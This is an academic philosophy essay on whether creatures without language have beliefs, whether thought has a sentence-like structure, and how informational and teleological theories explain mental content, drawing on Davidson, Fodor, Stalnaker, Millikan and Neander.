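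The argument is valid, and the first premise is plausible. Whether the other two are true depends on what having the concept of belief involves. Roskies thinks that if it involves understanding that other people can have false beliefs, young children refute one of these two premises. A two-year-old who says "I think the ball is under the bed" surely has a belief. If the usual tests are right that she does not yet understand false beliefs, premise 2 is false. If even infants understand them, as other experiments suggest, premise 3 is false.

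Davidson probably had something less demanding in mind, since he often writes of a concept of objective truth. Having that concept requires only some grasp that the world can differ from how one takes it to be. He thought surprise was a sign of this grasp. If I believe there is a coin in my pocket and find the pocket empty, I am surprised because I realise that my belief was false.

Roskies replies that creatures without language can be surprised. In an experiment by Karen Wynn, five-month-old infants watched one toy, then a second, being placed behind a screen. They looked longer when the screen came down to reveal only one toy than when it revealed both. Roskies takes this to show that the infants noticed a mismatch between what they expected and what they saw, and believed what they saw. If that is enough for the concept of objective truth, the concept does not require language.

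Davidson could answer that an infant might notice the mismatch without also thinking that its expectation was *false*. I think this is a fair reply to the experiment, but it makes premise 2 much harder to accept. I don't see why a creature should need thoughts about its own mistakes in order to make one. Ludwig notes that psychologists have described a stage at which children can speak but cannot recognise that they once had a false belief. Such children would have beliefs without being capable of surprise in Davidson's sense. An omniscient being would never be surprised either, and it would be strange to conclude that it had no beliefs.

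Ludwig nevertheless accepts premise 2 for another reason. He argues that anyone with beliefs must have some about which actions will achieve which ends. That requires the concept of an action, which involves the concepts of belief and desire. But this seems too strong a requirement for simple believers. A dog might believe that digging will get it a bone without thinking of digging as something done for a reason.

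Roskies also considers a reading on which having the concept of belief means being able to attribute beliefs, as such, to others. There is no compelling evidence that animals can do this, so premise 3 may be true on this reading, but premise 2 then has little support. Roskies concludes that Davidson's premises are all true only if "concept of belief" changes its meaning between them, in which case the conclusion does not follow.

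### Two speakers and a table

Davidson uses what he calls triangulation to explain why understanding that beliefs can be false requires language. For example, a child learning the word "table" from her father makes roughly the right sound near a table, and he smiles. Each is responding both to the table and to the other.

Davidson thinks that this triangle helps to settle what the child's response is about. The table causes it, but so do the light from the table and the pattern on her retina. The table is the cause that she shares with her father, and that is why her response is about the table. The triangle is also supposed to give her the idea of error, since she and her father sometimes react differently to the same thing. Ludwig reconstructs this second part of the proposal along these lines:

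1. To have the concept of belief, a creature must have the concept of error.
2. It can have the concept of error only if there is something in its experience to which the concept correctly applies.
3. There is such a thing only if the creature communicates with others, has done so, or could do so.
4. So only a creature that meets this condition has the concept of belief.

Ludwig doubts step 2, because it might be enough for the creature to have reason to *think* that the concept applies. Step 3 is even more doubtful, because I can use the idea of error to correct something I believed yesterday, or to explain why a dog is barking up the wrong tree, without talking to anyone.

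Roskies finds two further problems. First, the triangle seems to need some joint activity, but not necessarily speech. Meerkats that follow one another's gaze to a predator also respond to each other and to a shared object. Second, the child can learn from her father that there is a world independent of her only if she already takes *him* to be part of that world. These objections weaken the claim about error more than the idea that a shared cause determines what a response is about, but that idea does not support Davidson's conclusion about language.

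### Denial or doubt?

Davidson may not have meant to deny that animals think. Some of his readers take him to be a sceptic who holds that we could never confirm that a creature without language has beliefs. Attributing beliefs to a dog helps us explain its behaviour, but an engineer might explain a heat-seeking missile's behaviour in the same way, so the usefulness of the explanation does not show that the dog really has beliefs. Davidson's own remarks give this reading some support. He writes of monkeys that cry out at danger, "I am not arguing that they don't have intentions or beliefs." He also admits that he does not know how to show that a shared world is the only source of the idea of objective truth.

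The sceptical reading makes the conclusion more modest, but it is hard to combine with interpretationism. If the best interpretation of a creature settles what it believes, it cannot have beliefs that no interpreter could ever confirm. The doubt may also apply to people, because Davidson accepts that equally good interpretations of a speaker can differ. If such differences are a reason to doubt that dogs have beliefs, they seem to be a reason to doubt that people do.

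### Speaks's two kinds of belief

Speaks openly explains some beliefs, but not all, in terms of public language. The account builds on a principle that few people would dispute: anyone who is disposed to accept a sentence which means that p believes that p. Speaks holds that having such a belief consists in this disposition. An example from Tyler Burge shows that the meaning of the sentence matters as well as the disposition. Two people are disposed to do and say exactly the same things, and both say "I have arthritis". In one person's community the word refers only to a disease of the joints, and in the other's it also covers a disease of the thigh. The two seem to express different beliefs, although the only relevant difference is what the word means in their communities.

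Animals and infants do not accept sentences, so Speaks explains their beliefs by their dispositions and goals. If a dog is disposed to dig in order to get a bone, it believes that digging will get it the bone. It also believes whatever this trivially presupposes, for example that there is a bone in the yard. Speaks takes the dog's goals to be largely biological needs, so the account does not have to assume that the dog already has desires with propositional contents.

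These beliefs can only be about what the animal perceives, so an animal that eats something for its vitamin B has no beliefs about vitamins. A dog that has never left Ohio cannot have beliefs about Japan, but a person who has never left Ohio can, because that person has words for things outside their experience. Speaks also expects animals' beliefs to be somewhat indeterminate, which fits Davidson's observation about Malcolm's dog without denying that the dog has beliefs.

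The danger of circularity lies in what accepting a sentence presupposes. Speaks tries to explain meaning, understanding and sincerity by intentional action:

- **Meaning** might depend on how people are disposed to use sentences, since two communities with the same dispositions, in the same surroundings, would seem to speak languages with the same meanings.
- **Understanding** a name might be a practical ability. Someone has it if they picked up the name from a competent speaker, use it grammatically and perhaps accept correction.
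- **Sincerity** might be the normal condition, so that only insincerity needs explaining. A liar is disposed to accept, at least inwardly, a sentence which says that she does not believe what she is telling you.

That leaves intentional action, which philosophers usually explain by the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions. Speaks admits to having no alternative explanation but argues that action may still be more basic than belief. Suppose a friend tells you that there is a square on the blackboard behind your left shoulder, and you reach back to touch it. You can now have thoughts about that particular square, and not merely about whatever square happens to be there. Speaks suggests that this is because you are trying to touch it, so that the action makes the belief possible. (Speaks concedes that simply being *able* to touch it might be enough.)

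The example is ingenious, but you would not reach back at all if you did not believe your friend. Speaks can reply that a belief about whatever square is there cannot direct your action at this particular one. But that belief may still be part of what makes your movement intentional, in which case some beliefs still come before the action. Speaks also points out that we happily explain beliefs by perceptions without a full account of perception. That is a reason not to dismiss the proposal, but the comparison is imperfect, because almost everyone explains action by belief and hardly anyone explains perception that way.

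### What each view has to accept

Speaks can say that infants and animals have beliefs, but the account then needs two parts. Speaks connects them through the way belief and desire normally lead to action. For example, if a man says that there are no beans in the cupboard, wants some and could easily buy them, but doesn't try to, he may not have been sincere. Brandom and Davidson have a simpler account of belief but a more surprising view of who has beliefs. Few people will object to Davidson's remark that a week-old infant is not a rational creature, but it is harder to accept that a one-year-old looking for a hidden toy has no belief about where it is.

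Both also have trouble explaining how anyone learned the first language. The child who learns "table" learns it from a father who can already speak, and who learned from his own parents. Triangulation may explain how each generation passes thought on to the next, but not how there came to be a first teacher. Sellars avoids the question by starting his story with people who have already mastered a language. On Speaks's view, the first speakers could have had perceptions, goals and simple beliefs before they had language, which would have given them something to start from.

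Nelson argues that if acquiring concepts requires language, nobody could ever acquire one. To join in the practice of giving reasons, a child has to work out what adults are talking about and notice when they object. If doing so requires concepts, she needs concepts before she can acquire any. If it does not, abilities that do not depend on language are enough for her to begin, and some animals may have them too.

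Brandom also has to describe the social norms without relying on what the participants think. If holding the road worker responsible means *believing* that she ought to have checked the bridge, he has explained meaning by belief and belief by meaning. He could instead describe only what people do, such as challenging her or ignoring her next note. But people sometimes challenge a speaker who has done nothing wrong, so we cannot identify the norms by listing their reactions. Brandom accepts this and does not try to reduce norms to anything else. He avoids the circle by leaving correctness unexplained, much as Speaks leaves intentional action unexplained.

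Another solution is to look for norms simple enough to exist without language. Nelson's example is the pant grunt, which chimpanzees use to submit to others of higher rank. A chimpanzee that grunts accepts its lower rank, and the others can act on that and hold it to what it has signalled. If that is a genuine commitment, Brandom can explain how norms might have existed before anyone spoke, but he can no longer use norms to show that only speakers have concepts.

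## Whether thoughts are built like sentences

Sellars and Davidson looked to public language to explain thought. Jerry Fodor kept the idea that thinking resembles using a language, but held that people think in an inner language that nobody speaks. If he is right, creatures that have not yet learned any words could have thoughts as complex as sentences, which thought-first philosophers seem to need.

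According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, William of Ockham gave the idea its first systematic treatment around 1323. Philosophers lost interest in it during the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. Fodor revived it in 1975, arguing that the best psychological theories of the time already assumed it.

In Fodor's version, the vehicle of a thought is a sentence of the inner language, which philosophers call Mentalese. Mentalese presumably consists of patterns of activity in the brain. It has words, and the meaning of a sentence depends on what its words mean and how they fit together. It has no sounds, and nobody uses it to communicate. If we write its words in capitals, the road worker's belief might be the sentence BRIDGE CLOSED.

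### What inner sentences explain

Philosophers call thought "systematic" because people who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. This is hard to explain if each thought is a separate state without parts, like a signal flag that stands for a whole message, since a navy could have a flag for one message and none for the other. But if both thoughts consist of the words JOHN, LOVES and MARY in different orders, anyone with the means to think one has the means to think the other. Structure also lets a small vocabulary produce many sentences. A hundred names and fifty verbs like LOVES yield half a million simple ones (50 × 100 × 100).

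Inner sentences also suggest how a physical system could reason. Suppose the worker believes BRIDGE CLOSED & FERRY RUNNING. A machine can follow the rule "copy whatever stands to the left of the & sign" without knowing anything about bridges or ferries, because the rule depends only on the symbols' shapes and positions. The copy is true whenever the original sentence is. The rule works for any two sentences joined by &, which would explain why someone who can draw one inference of this form can draw the others. Fodor combined this idea from modern logic with Alan Turing's work on computing machines, and thought the combination showed how rational thinking could be a mechanical process.

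Neural networks offer another way to model thinking, but Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that they leave systematicity unexplained. An engineer can build a network that represents both that John loves Mary and that Mary loves John, but can just as well build one that represents only the first. So something other than being a network must explain why all the minds we find are systematic. Some critics reply that evolution could explain it, since animals need to keep track of objects whose properties keep changing. Others deny that thought is as systematic as Fodor supposed.

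### Field's two tasks

Hartry Field pointed out that inner sentences divide the problem of explaining belief in two. The worker believes that the bridge is closed if and only if there is an inner sentence S such that:

1. S plays the role of a belief in her thinking, and
2. S means that the bridge is closed.

Philosophers often call the role of a belief the "belief box", a label that goes back to Schiffer. Sentences in the box serve as premises in reasoning and combine with sentences in a "desire box" to produce action. If a sentence meaning that a bridge is closed were in someone's desire box instead of her belief box, she would want the bridge to be closed.

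People also believe many things that they have never put into a sentence of any kind. You presumably believed that there are no elephants on Jupiter before anyone mentioned it. Dennett gives the example of a chess program that, according to a rival designer, "thinks it should get its queen out early". This description helps an opponent beat the program, although nothing in the program corresponds to that sentence. Fodor answers by applying the two conditions only to beliefs that play a part in a person's reasoning. The program behaves as if it followed a rule about the queen, but it never uses such a rule to choose its moves, so it does not need a sentence that states one.

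Field's first task can be done without mentioning meanings, because we can describe how sentences enter and leave the boxes by their shapes alone. The second task, explaining what the sentences mean, could bring the circularity back. Since Mentalese sentences consist of words, a philosopher does not have to explain the meaning of each sentence separately, but still has to explain why BRIDGE means bridges. The rules of inference cannot explain this, because a machine that copies whatever stands to the left of the & sign would do exactly the same if BRIDGE stood for tunnels.

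One possible answer is that BRIDGE means bridges because its owner uses it to store what she learns from English sentences containing "bridge". This explains the inner word's meaning by the English word's meaning, which is circular if English words get their meanings from thoughts. The language of thought hypothesis is compatible with this answer, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts Sellars, who put public language first, among the philosophers who accepted something like it. To avoid the circle, Fodor needs a further theory, such as one based on a causal connection between BRIDGE and bridges. Such theories can usually be adapted to brain states that are not sentences, so it is debatable how much the inner sentences contribute to explaining intentionality.

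### Learning the word "cat"

Fodor had a separate reason for thinking that the inner words have their meanings first. On his view, children learn what "cat" means by forming and testing hypotheses. The correct hypothesis is that "cat" refers to cats. To form it, a child must already be able to think about cats, and so must have the inner word CAT.

But if the child also learned the concept CAT by testing hypotheses, the child would need another inner language in which to form them, and so on without end. Fodor replied that children do not learn Mentalese. He called concepts innate, but meant only that people do not learn them. People still need suitable experiences before they can think about carburettors, but on his view acquiring the concept is more like catching a cold than confirming a hypothesis.

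Many of Fodor's readers found this almost absurd. The usual objection is that people can learn concepts without testing hypotheses. Nicholas Shea, for example, argues that neural network models show one way to do this. If a child can acquire the word and the concept together, by gradually mastering the use of "cat", Fodor's argument does not show that CAT came first. If CAT did come first, its content cannot consist in the child's mastery of the word, and we still don't know what makes it about cats.

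A similar regress threatens Fodor's account of understanding. The cyclist understands the worker's note because he knows what its words mean. If he also had to know what his own inner words mean, he would need further inner words for that knowledge. Fodor answers that people think *in* Mentalese and do not read it. This seems right. The note has its meaning because people interpret it, so the inner sentence BRIDGE CLOSED, if there is such a thing, must get its meaning in some other way.

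### Angus and his map

A belief might also be stored in a form other than a sentence. Stalnaker's Angus, who believes that Edinburgh is closer to Liverpool than to London, may store this belief on a mental map. The map could have a mark for each city, with Liverpool's mark about half as far from Edinburgh's as London's is. No mark stands for "closer than", but Angus can compare the two distances when he plans a trip. The map also shows how far Liverpool is from London, which the sentence expressing his belief does not.

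A defender of inner sentences could say that Angus has the belief only implicitly at first, and forms the matching sentence when somebody asks him. Stalnaker replies that Angus must represent the structure of the English question to understand it, but this is information about the question, and his information about the cities may remain in the form of a map.

Perhaps the that-clause describes how Angus would put his belief into words, rather than how he stores it. Stalnaker finds this more promising, but tests it with an imagined species of solitary Martians. Each one hatches long after its only parent has died and never meets another of its kind. The Martians calculate, run experiments and form theories, but have no reason to speak or write. It is hard to deny that they have states that are about the world, even though they are not disposed to say anything. People, too, take many things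 for granted without being in a position to express them.

However, a map cannot represent every thought. It can show a closed bridge, but no ordinary map shows that either the bridge is closed or the ferry is late, or that if the bridge is closed, the ferry will be full. People have beliefs like these. Angus's case therefore shows that a belief need not have a sentence-like vehicle, but it does not show that human thought could do without such vehicles. Many cognitive scientists accept that thought uses several formats, and Fodor himself suggested that mental images work together with Mentalese.

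### Content as a set of possible situations

For Stalnaker, the content of a belief is the set of possible situations in which it is true. The belief that the bridge is closed rules out every situation in which the bridge is open. If the worker then learns that the ferry is running, only the situations in which the bridge is closed and the ferry is running remain. The belief that the bridge and the tunnel are closed implies that the bridge is closed, because the bridge is closed in every situation in which both are closed. These sets have no subjects or verbs, so two thinkers can share a belief even if one uses a map and the other uses sentences.

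As Stanley explains in *“Assertion” and Intentionality*, Stalnaker thinks that beliefs guide action by distinguishing between ways the world might be, and that it does not matter how a thinker distinguishes them. Stalnaker connects a mental state to a set of these possible situations through the information the state would carry under normal conditions, without mentioning the meanings of words.

The main difficulty is that necessary truths rule out no possibilities. In every possible situation 0 = 0, 17 is prime, and the angles of a Euclidean triangle add up to 180 degrees, so on Stalnaker's account these three truths have the same content. As Stanley observes, it follows that there is only one mathematical truth and that we all know it. Beliefs about other matters raise the same problem, since the account implies that anyone who believes a claim also believes everything that follows from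 it, even if the proof would take years to find.

Stalnaker replies that people who seem ignorant of a necessary truth lack information about how something represents the world. For example, someone who doubts that a fortnight is fourteen days does not know what "fortnight" means. To extend this to mathematics, Stalnaker imagines a community of English speakers who count in base eight, so that "ten" is their word for eight. A child there believes what he would express by saying "twenty-six times one hundred equals twenty-six hundred". We would write this as 22 × 64 = 1,408, but it seems wrong to say that the child believes that, because his belief is partly about the numerals.

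The example is persuasive but does not solve the whole problem. A student may know what every symbol in a theorem means and how the symbols combine. This information entails that the theorem is true, so on Stalnaker's account the student should believe it before seeing a proof. The Martians, too, may know that 17 is prime before they work out the theorem about triangles. Since they have no public notation, the information they lack would have to concern their own inner representations. So for mathematics, Stalnaker seems to need inner symbols that a thinker can have beliefs about, which is a step towards Fodor's view, though not towards public language.

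Public language helps to fix the content of some thoughts, as Stalnaker accepts. Someone who first hears of Berdichev in the sentence "Balzac was married in Berdichev" can come to believe something about that town. If the name had referred to Novokuznetsk, the same inner state would have been a belief about Novokuznetsk. Balzac's wife could have believed that he was married in Berdichev without relying on any name. This dependence on language need not be circular, because the thoughts of people who knew the town directly could explain what the name refers to, and the name could then help to explain what later hearers believe.

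### What a that-clause measures

Robert Matthews, among others, compares reporting a belief to measuring a physical quantity, to explain how we can report contents in clauses that have grammar even if the contents have none. Davidson's comparison with Celsius and Fahrenheit is an early version of the idea. Thermometer readings are useful because some relations among the numbers match relations among temperatures. For example, warmer water gets a higher number. Other relations among the numbers match nothing in the water. Forty is twice twenty, but water at 40°C is not twice as hot as water at 20°C. In Fahrenheit, the same temperatures are 104 and 68, and 104 is not twice 68.

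A that-clause's relations to other sentences might similarly pick out the worker's belief. "The bridge is closed" is incompatible with "The bridge is open", and her belief tends to keep her from believing that the bridge is open. The clause can capture this relation even if no part of her state corresponds to the word "bridge". The analogy explains why it is a mistake to assume that the state is structured like the clause, but it does not refute Fodor. Some features of the clause may well match features of the state, just as the order of the numbers matches the order of temperatures, but only evidence can show which ones do.

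Physicists can also say what temperature is without mentioning the numbers on a thermometer. A measurement account of belief likewise needs to describe the worker's state, and its relations to the world, without relying on the clause. If the clause were correct only because English speakers would choose it, the content of her belief would still depend on English.

### Thoughts that resist translation

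For some thoughts there may be no sentence that fits. Beck (2019), in *Can we really know what animals are thinking?*, argues that animals think but that we cannot say precisely what they think. When the chimpanzee Sarah saw someone struggling to reach some bananas, she chose a stick over a key. For someone stuck in a cage, she chose the key. The researchers credited her with concepts such as intention and belief, others objected, and hundreds of later studies have not settled how to describe what chimpanzees think. Beck's explanation runs roughly as follows:

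1. We can translate the sentences of another language largely because we can match its words with ours.
2. Animal thoughts have parts, but they combine so differently from words that none of them matches a word of ours.
3. So there is no precise way to translate an animal's thought into a sentence.

Beck compares animal thoughts to the *Mona Lisa*. "A woman smirking slyly" also fits countless other faces. A list giving the colour of every dot would enable someone to reproduce the painting, but the list would be about dots, and the painting is about a woman. (Beck does not think that animals literally think in pictures.)

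According to Danón (2016), in *El pensamiento animal y su expresión lingüística*, Beck rejects three other explanations for why animal thoughts have not been translated exactly into words. The first is that researchers may need more time, but forty years of work have brought no real progress on exact translations. The second is that animals cannot tell us what they think, but experiments can often take the place of speech. The third is that their thoughts may be unfamiliar to us, but so is Aristotle's notion of *psyche*, which historians still try to put into modern words.

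Danón thinks Beck dismisses unfamiliar content too quickly. A dog digging up a bone knows it can chew, eat and play with the bone, but probably doesn't know that bones are parts of skeletons. The word "bone" therefore implies too much to describe the dog's thought, while "food" is too broad because it also covers vegetables and noodles, which the dog likes less. This mismatch could remain even if the dog thought in inner sentences, because its inner word for bones might not group things as ours does.

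Whether format alone can prevent translation depends on what counts as having the same content. For Stalnaker, a sentence captures a thought if both are true in the same situations, even if they have no matching parts. On this view, Beck's first premise looks too strong, although English may still lack a manageable sentence that is true in exactly the right situations. *Thoughts Animals Can Think* (2001), a University of Toronto dissertation, uses Stalnaker's theory to answer the argument that animals have no beliefs because nobody can specify precisely enough what they believe. It treats a related theory by Jon Barwise and John Perry as even more helpful. Any lack of an exact translation may reflect only the limits of our sentences, and it is no reason to deny that Malcolm's dog believed something about the cat.

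### Evidence that does not come from words

A creature's speech cannot by itself show that it thinks in inner sentences, since the speech would have the structure of sentences whatever produced it. The grammar of our reports cannot show it either. Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2023), in *The best game in town*, therefore look for evidence where public language has less influence, including in perception, infants and animals. They list six properties of a language of thought:

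- It has separate parts, so that a representation of a pink square can lose PINK and keep SQUARE.
- The parts stay the same when they change roles, as JOHN does in JOHN LOVES MARY and MARY LOVES JOHN.
- It applies predicates to subjects, and the result is true or false.
- It has logical symbols such as NOT and OR.
- Thinkers can use its sentences in automatic inferences, without relying on a public language.
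- Its symbols can stand for abstract categories, such as bottles in general, without specifying a shape or colour.

Other formats may share some of these properties. Bumblebees, for example, can recognise by sight an object they have encountered only in the dark. This suggests that they represent shape in a way that is not tied to one sense, but it does not show that the representation has a grammar. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues instead argue that the properties tend to occur together, which would be surprising if there were no languages of thought.

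Some of their best evidence concerns how people remember objects they have seen. People can forget an object's colour but remember its orientation, or the reverse, and they often attribute a feature of one object to another. Separate symbols explain this better than a mental picture, in which the same part represents both a square's pink colour and its shape. Some of these effects persist when people have to keep repeating words, which makes it hard to name what they see.

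The evidence for logical symbols is weaker. In an experiment by Cesana-Arlotti and colleagues, 12-month-olds saw a snake and a ball, which then disappeared behind a screen. A cup picked up one of them, but the infants could not see which. When the snake came out, the infants seemed to infer that the ball was in the cup, since they looked longer when the cup turned out not to hold it. Their pupils widened and their eyes moved like those of adults reasoning SNAKE OR BALL, NOT SNAKE, SO BALL.

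But an infant could succeed without OR or NOT. It might remember both objects and match the snake it now sees with the snake it remembers, which leaves the ball for the cup. Matching could produce the same eye movements and pupil widening. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues acknowledge that Susan Carey, a central figure in this research, is sceptical of interpretations like theirs. Better evidence would come from a task that infants could solve by logic but not by matching remembered objects. The infants would also have to be too young to understand the word "no", which many children understand by about eighteen months.

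Other critics accept that models with inner sentences are sometimes useful, but doubt that brain processes fully fit them. A system could also have sentence-like representations without computing with them as Turing's machines do. In a neural network, a pattern across many units might represent that the bridge is closed, while the calculations operate on single units that represent nothing on their own. The six properties mostly concern representation, so evidence for them would not show that the brain works like a Turing machine. In their response to the critics, *The language-of-thought hypothesis as a working hypothesis in cognitive science* (2023), Quilty-Dunn and colleagues say that many specific empirical questions remain.

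None of these experiments completes Field's second task. Researchers who write BALL for an infant's inner symbol have already decided what the symbol stands for by observing what the infant responds to and expects. They do not rely on the infant knowing any words, so their evidence is not circular, but they do assume that a state can be about balls because of how it is connected to balls and to what the infant does.

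## Fixing content by information, function and successful action

Field's second task was to explain why an inner symbol such as BALL stands for balls. Some philosophers appeal to what causes the symbol to occur, others to the function that evolution or learning has given it, and others to the success of the actions it leads to. All of them try to explain this without using words such as "means" and "refers".

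### Information, and why it leaves no room for error

Twelve rings in a tree stump carry the information that the tree lived for twelve years, even if nobody ever counts them. The philosopher Fred Dretske hoped to build content out of this relation, which he called indication. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), he eventually held that a state R indicates a condition C if and only if:

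- C obtains, and
- given that R occurs and that certain background conditions hold, the probability of C is 1.

Dretske's first definition also mentioned background knowledge. He had to remove this, because knowledge has content, and content was what he wanted to explain.

Stalnaker defines information in terms of what would have happened otherwise. If the bridge's closing caused the road worker's state, and she would not have been in that state had the bridge been open, her state carries the information that the bridge is closed.

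But a state can carry the information that the bridge is closed only if the bridge is closed, whereas people can believe that it is closed when it isn't. Suppose that cats usually cause a certain state in Joan's brain, but one evening a small fox causes it. She seems to have mistaken a fox for a cat. If states simply represent whatever they carry information about, however, she has made no mistake:

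1. Joan's state sometimes occurs when there is a small fox and no cat.
2. So it does not carry the information that there is a cat.
3. At most, it carries the information that there is a cat or a small fox.
4. So that is what it represents, and it is true.

Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. Anything that might have fooled Joan becomes one more thing that her state correctly represents.

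Stalnaker allows for error by adding normal conditions. On his account, a state represents that P if and only if it would carry the information that P under normal conditions. Joan's state represents that there is a cat because, in daylight, she would have been in that state only if there had been a cat. The fox caused it at dusk, so her state was false.

On this account, the content of a state depends on which conditions are normal. In good light, Joan's state carries the information that there is a cat, but in bad light it carries only the information that there is a cat or a small fox. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, Fodor asked why the content should be fixed by what the state carries in good light rather than in bad. It would be circular to answer that good light is normal because Joan recognises cats correctly in it. Stalnaker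 says that we have to discover empirically which conditions are normal, as part of explaining what a believer can and cannot do. This is reasonable, but the evidence must come from something other than the contents of the believer's thoughts.

Stalnaker's account can also depend on linguistic meaning. For beliefs picked up from others, like the one about Balzac's wedding in Berdichev, his normal conditions include the truth of what people say, which depends on what their words mean. Joan's belief about the cat has no such condition.

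Dretske once thought that training could settle what a state represents. A teacher trains a pupil until only cats produce the state, and if anything else produces it later, the pupil has made an error. Fodor replied that a fox would also have produced the state during training if the pupil had seen one, so the pupil may have learned to recognise anything that is either a cat or a fox. If we say that the teacher *intended* the state to pick out only cats, we are explaining the pupil's thoughts by the teacher's.

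Fodor's own solution, the asymmetric dependence theory, relies on neither teachers nor normal conditions. Fodor holds that a state is about cats if all its other causes can produce it only because cats can, and not the other way round. If cats could no longer cause Joan's state, foxes could not either, but cats could still cause it if foxes could not. However, an electrode in Joan's brain could presumably produce the state whether or not cats could. It is also unclear why the effect of foxes should depend on the effect of cats. The obvious explanation is that Joan takes foxes for cats, which presupposes that her state is about cats. Several critics, including Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, have objected that the theory presupposes meaning here.

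### Giving a state a job

A heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping blood. On the usual account, this is because earlier hearts pumped blood and natural selection preserved them for doing so. Functions therefore set a standard that things can fail to meet, and teleosemantics uses this standard to explain how a state can be false. Dretske later proposed that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating.

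These functions must not depend on anyone's purposes, or the account would explain content by content. Functions that come from natural selection meet this condition, because natural selection has no purposes. Some critics see a different circularity, because a trait's function depends on the history of traits of the same type, but biologists often sort traits into types by their functions. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* includes Karen Neander and Alex Rosenberg's reply that we can first trace a line of inheritance, such as the one from the forelimbs of flying birds to the flippers of penguins, and then divide it where selection for flight stopped. Neither step requires us to already know the function of flippers.

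Dretske himself raised a difficulty, using the example of certain ocean bacteria. They contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, which also takes them down into sediment with little oxygen, where they thrive. Someone with a bar magnet can lead them up into oxygen-rich water, where they die. If the function of the magnets is to indicate where the low-oxygen sediment is, they have misrepresented it, but if their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they have represented it correctly. Selection favoured both, because the magnets indicate the sediment *by* indicating the field.

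The same difficulty affects human perception. Buckner, in *The Semantic Problem(s) with Research on Animal Mind-Reading*, imagines a horse in a cow costume, with recorded moos and manure scent. It would fool anyone who recognises cows by how they look, sound and smell. Our thoughts of cows correlate more reliably with these cues than with cows, yet they are thoughts of cows. Dretske suggested that a creature represents the distant object, and not the cues, if it can keep learning new ways to detect that object, because then no fixed list of cues could replace the object as what the creature represents. But this condition seems to rule out content in innate perception, and Dretske later dropped it as a general requirement.

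Ruth Millikan looks at how other systems use a state as well as at what produces it. In her theory, a representation passes from a producer to a consumer, and selection has fitted the two to each other. Leaving out some refinements, her formula is:

- A representation has the content that P if P is what must be the case for its consumer to perform its function in the way that led selection to preserve consumers of that kind.

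When a beaver slaps its tail on the water, other beavers dive. Diving helped their ancestors survive because there was sometimes danger nearby when a tail slapped. So a slap represents danger at that place and time, and is false if there is none. False alarms may have been common, since the signal only had to be right often enough for diving to help beavers survive. The slap can represent danger without the beaver having the layered intentions that Grice required for meaning.

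Millikan applies the same formula to sentences, with speakers as producers and hearers as consumers. If this works, thoughts and sentences can each get their content from their own history of use, so the explanatory circle does not arise.

### Does a pellet fool the frog?

When something small, dark and moving passes a frog, the frog's visual system enters a certain state and its tongue shoots out. In a pond, it usually catches a fly this way. If an experimenter rolls a pellet past, the frog may snap at that too. Has the frog made a mistake?

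On Millikan's theory, a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake. The consumer of the state that triggers the snap is the system that controls the tongue, and natural selection preserved such systems because they fed frogs. They could do this only if there was food where the frog snapped, so the state represents frog food. The pellet isn't food, so the state is false.

Neander thinks that the frog has seen the pellet correctly. Her formula concerns the producer:

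- A perceptual state represents C if selection favoured the perceptual system for producing that state in response to C.

Frogs' eyes respond to size, darkness and movement. They have never responded to nutritional value, so selection cannot have favoured them for that. The state therefore represents something small, dark and moving, and the pellet is all three. Frogs can still make mistakes on this account. A frog with damage to its thalamus, a part of the brain, will snap at an experimenter's hand or even at its own limbs.

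Neander also has an answer to Dretske's difficulty about distant objects. The frog's visual system responds to light from the fly as well as to the fly, but selection favoured the response to light because it was a means of responding to the small, dark thing, not the other way round. A second clause in her formula therefore excludes the light. Other philosophers doubt that this clause fits well with the rest of her theory.

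Some philosophers prefer other contents. Nicholas Agar proposes "small, dark, moving frog food". Manolo Martínez proposes something like "fly", because belonging to a natural kind explains why the same things are so often small, dark and nutritious.

Fodor concluded that teleosemantics leaves content undetermined. Suppose a frog lives in a pond where all the flies, and nothing else, are small, dark and moving. Then we can describe the frog's success as snapping at flies or at small, dark, moving things. If the content depends on which description we choose, the theory has not explained it.

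A theory that said only that content depends on function would have a serious gap here, but Millikan and Neander both say more, and each theory implies a definite answer even in Fodor's pond. The frog's eyes respond to an object's being small and dark, not to its being nutritious, but only the nutrition feeds the frog. Millikan and Neander disagree about which part of the frog's history matters. Their disagreement can't be only about English labels, because they disagree about whether the pellet fools the frog.

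However, the choice between some of the labels depends on English. "Food" suggests a contrast with drink, and "fly" suggests a place in the classification of insects, but the frog may have nothing that corresponds to either. Danón's dog raised the same problem with "bone". If two descriptions agree on whether the state would be true or false for every stimulus that could produce it, a theory of content has no further fact to explain. Insisting that one of the English phrases must match the frog's state would be structural mirroring.

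Perhaps the question about the pellet has no definite answer either. Daniel Dennett considers this kind of indeterminacy harmless. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Karl Bergman compares it to vagueness and argues that it need not spread to human beliefs. This is somewhat plausible. A person can think that a pellet looks like food but isn't, and so has separate thoughts about how it looks and what it is. If the frog has only one state for both, we may have no reason to expect that state to have more definite content, though the frog can still be clearly right about a fly and wrong about a hand.

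Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu is a harder test for Millikan. The kimu are imaginary creatures, all colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a state that occurs in response to red. They enjoy being in this state, so every morning they climb a hill to see the red sunrise. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads. On Millikan's theory, the state represents the absence of snorf, since that is what made climbing useful. But a kimu may never have seen a snorf, and it would eagerly walk towards a red flag planted in the middle of a group of snorf.

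Neander's theory gives the more natural answer, that the kimu sees red. Carolyn Price defends Millikan by arguing that wanting to avoid snorf is a better reason for climbing a hill than wanting to see red. This argument seems weak, since people climb hills to see sunrises. Millikan's better reply is that creatures must sometimes represent properties that do not affect their senses. For example, a tortoise looking for something to eat must represent nutritional value, which it cannot see.

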